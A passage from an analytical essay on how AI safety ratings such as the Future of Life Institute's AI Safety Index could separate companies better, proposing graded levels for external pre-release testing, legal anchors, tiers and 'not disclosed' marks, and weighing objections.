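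No public ranking yet shows whether either proposal separates companies better. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Alaga rubric's designers proposed its criteria but did not apply them.

### External testing in five levels

An indicator is easier to apply if each level names something a rater can look up. Testing by outsiders before release could have these levels:

| Level | What the company has done |
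|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or nothing it has disclosed |
| 1 | Named an outside tester and the risks it tested before release |
| 2 | Also gave a tester access that customers don't get, such as a version without safeguards or the model's full reasoning |
| 3 | Also let a tester publish its own findings, even if the company reviews them first |
| 4 | Also finished the tests before wide use inside the company, and let a tester with no financial ties publish without approval |

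The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for July 2026 is detailed enough to place three companies:

| Company and model | Evidence | Yes or no | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Several testers, including UK and US government institutes; a version with few refusals; testers may publish pre-release findings after company review; tests ended after wide internal use | Yes | 3 |
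| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three named testers; safety filters off; the company wrote its own summary of the findings and had the final say | Yes | 2 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | The company told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests | No | 0 |

A yes-or-no score gives both OpenAI and Google DeepMind full marks. The five-level version puts them one level apart and shows what each would have to do to reach the next level.

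On the same evidence, Anthropic would be at level 3, because the UK's AI Security Institute had access to its model's full reasoning and may publish after company review. Meta would be at level 2. The institute found nothing for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, so they would join Z.ai at level 0. The five-level indicator separates 24 of the 36 pairs of companies, only four more than the yes-or-no version. All four additional pairs are among the companies that already had a yes, so the new levels remove a ceiling effect but leave the five companies at the bottom tied.

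The rubric would need easier levels on other indicators to separate those five. For example, xAI pays outsiders who report ordinary security flaws, though not problems with its models' behaviour, and the other four have no public programme. A level for ordinary security programmes would put xAI above them. xAI has also published test results on biology and hacking, while the institute found no comparable risk assessments from the other four. The reviewers seem to have noticed some of this, since they gave xAI a D- for risk assessment and the other four an F. Finer wording on outside testing, bug bounties or capability tests would do little to separate those four from one another, because there is little evidence to grade.

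The order of the levels also affects the result. Meta's outside tests ended before wide internal use of its model, and OpenAI's ended afterwards. If level 3 required tests to finish before wide internal use and level 4 required letting testers publish, Meta would rise to level 3 and OpenAI would fall to level 2. Putting the rarer practice higher is a reasonable rule, though rarer practices aren't necessarily more important. It favours the original order, because two companies let testers publish and only Meta is known to have finished testing in time.

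Anyone who writes rubric levels after reading the evidence can tailor them to the companies. A fairer trial would fix the wording now, give it to two raters who had not seen the results, and have both apply it to the next models the companies release. The raters might still disagree about whether testing an early version of a model counts, since developers often keep changing a model until release.

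Rewriting one indicator would barely change the overall score. With equal weights, a one-level lead on external testing would add about 0.03 points to the overall score. A company that led by one level on all six risk-assessment indicators would gain about 1.1 points in the domain and 0.18 overall. Readers would therefore miss most of the difference between companies unless the rater published each company's indicator levels.

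### Legal requirements as anchors

Raters could take their rubric levels from laws instead of defining the levels themselves. The Future of Life Institute already shows its reviewers the relevant legal provisions, but does not use them as grade thresholds.

For external testing, the provisions differ a lot in what they demand:

| Text | Requirement |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | When releasing a new model, large developers summarise how far outside evaluators were involved |
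| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, with adequate access, information, time and resources |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | An outside auditor checks each year whether the developer has followed the law's framework requirements |

The three state laws would support only a very low level, because a company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. The EU's Code is close to level 2 above. Its examples of adequate access include access to a model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It excuses a company if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Mistral has signed the Code but has not publicly mentioned any outside tests of its flagship model. A rater can't tell from that whether Mistral has broken its promise or qualifies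 for an exception.

The Illinois audits could eventually separate companies' scores on independent review, where all nine are now tied. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These conditions are clear enough for two raters to check the same way.

Because the rater didn't invent legal anchors, a company can't easily dismiss a low score on them as one organisation's opinion. Legislators could also see directly which companies already do what a law requires. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggest mapping one to the other in future work.

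The main drawback is that laws tend to set minimums. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. If every company met that minimum, they would all get the top score on a rating based on it, so the rater would need to add levels beyond what the law requires.

The legal texts are not entirely absolute either, because the Code calls for evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that rises as the best companies improve. Raters may also be unable to see the best evidence of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must submit a report on each model, including any external evaluations, before release. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a rater would often have to grade what the company chose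 to make public.

### Other changes and their costs

Several other changes would help readers interpret the scores, though not all of them would spread the scores out.

| Change | Main gain | Main cost | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable levels | Raters can check them | Companies can write to them | In workplace ratings, with modest gains |
| Legal anchors | Outside authority | A ceiling once all comply | As background in the AI Safety Index |
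| Unchanged linking items | Shows whether companies or standards moved | Keeps old flaws | In exams; nine items in the Transparency Index |
| Rescaling rule set in advance | Limits arbitrary changes | Breaks the series when it applies | On the EU energy label |
| Decimals and reviewer spread | Shows which gaps are noise | Draws attention to tiny gaps | V-Dem publishes uncertainty |
| Domain profiles | Strengths and weaknesses don't cancel | Harder to report | By the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, beside totals |
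| Tiers in place of ranks | Removes meaningless order | Adds new cut-offs | Partly, in the Transparency Index's three groups |
| "Not disclosed" mark | Separates silence from a known absence | May reward silence | In the AI Safety Index's evidence, not its grades |

No rating organization has tested these changes by having comparable panels grade the same AI developers with and without them. Their use elsewhere shows that they are practical, but not how much they would help separate AI developers.

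**Linking items.** The AI Safety Index kept 35 of its indicators in July 2026, but they can't be used to compare grades between editions because reviewers grade whole domains, not individual indicators. It would be simpler for the new panel to regrade one or two evidence files from the previous edition. For example, the December panel gave DeepSeek's file 1.02. If the July panel had given the same file about 0.5, the graders' standards would have changed. If it had given the file about 1.0, the newer evidence would explain the fall in DeepSeek's grade. Regrading would give each reviewer a little more to read, and reviewers might remember the published grade.

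The trigger for rescaling the energy label depends on sales, so a safety rating needs a different one. A rater could promise to split a level once 60% of companies had been on it for two editions in a row and the evidence showed different practices among them. Existential safety would have met both conditions by December 2025, because enough companies had received Fs and their practices differed. Independent review would not qualify, because all nine companies are on the same level but the evidence shows no differences in practice among them. The rater should publish scores on both scales for one edition so that readers can follow the change.

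The institute could restore the decimal domain scores that it left out of its main results in July 2026, and add the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades. These changes would take almost no work. Alaga and colleagues recommend reporting the variance and the graders' reasons for each criterion. When only two reviewers grade a domain, the institute could leave out the spread, because the average and spread together would reveal both grades, though not who gave which.

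**Profiles.** In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had almost equal totals and similar profiles, with the same letter grade in five of six domains. Z.ai's overall lead over xAI comes from current harms, where Z.ai has a C- and xAI an F, but xAI has the better grade in risk assessment and safety frameworks. A customer and a regulator might reasonably prefer different companies. Readers can still average the letters, and many probably will.

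**Tiers.** If the institute started a new tier at every gap of more than 0.3 points, the nine companies would fall into four tiers. This would be a fairer summary than nine ranks because it would keep readers from seeing differences that aren't there, but it could also hide real ones. The last tier would hold five companies, from Z.ai down to Mistral. No gap between neighbours in that tier is large, but the 0.55-point difference between its top and bottom companies may well be real.

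A rubric could mark undisclosed practices as "not disclosed" instead of scoring them as failures. The effect is clearest on the five-level indicator. Z.ai's level is known to be 0 because the company said so. The levels for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral could in principle be anything from 0 to 4. Meta's could be 2, 3 or 4, because it has not said whether its testers may publish or have financial ties to it. If the rater counts a pair as separated only when the two ranges don't overlap, the number of separated pairs falls from 24 to 6, so most of the apparent separation depends on treating non-disclosure as failure.

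That assumption is often sensible. Companies like to advertise outside testing, so one that never mentions it has probably done little. A rater that left undisclosed items out of the average would also give companies a reason to hide bad news. It would be better to keep scoring silence as zero and print the mark beside the score, so readers know which zeros a company could remove by answering a question.

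### Objections to finer levels

Companies can see from detailed levels exactly what to write. A company could reach level 2 above, for example, by hiring one friendly firm for a few days. Stelling and colleagues concede that their own ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. The Future of Life Institute's panel similarly warned that new AI laws would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously and did not treat them as "box-ticking exercises".

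Vague rubric levels don't prevent empty compliance, because they can reward a long and confident document. It is better to require evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a report that a tester publishes under its own name is harder to fake than a developer's promise of "independent evaluation". A rater could also announce that it will investigate a few randomly chosen indicators in depth for each edition, without saying which. That would discourage empty compliance, but it is only a proposal, and it would need testers willing to talk.

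Easier lower levels may also make weak companies look better than they are. A company at level 1 of 4 could advertise a score of 25% for naming a single tester. To prevent this, the rater could mark the level it considers adequate and replace the percentage with a description that is hard to advertise, such as "Level 1, below the adequate level of 4." The lower levels should also add few points to any total, since their purpose is to tell weak companies apart.

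The strongest objection is that a scale on which everyone fails may give readers the right message. AFP's headline, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), conveyed the panel's main conclusion, which a table of small improvements might have obscured. The right standard may also be far from anything companies do now. Alaga and colleagues raise the possibility that an ideal framework would rule out training the most advanced models until someone could formally verify that they were safe. By that standard, the differences between today's frameworks would be minor.

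But the same AFP story reported that Anthropic had scored highest, so a strict scale doesn't stop the press from ranking companies. It only gives the press less information about those that failed. A rater can add levels below the pass mark without moving it, and still report that none of the nine companies passed.

Whether to add finer levels at the low end of a rubric should depend on what they would measure. A partial improvement in outside testing has some value, because testing can catch a dangerous flaw before a model's release even if the company's other safeguards are poor. The case for finer levels is much weaker in existential safety, where a slightly more detailed plan may have no value if it still wouldn't work.
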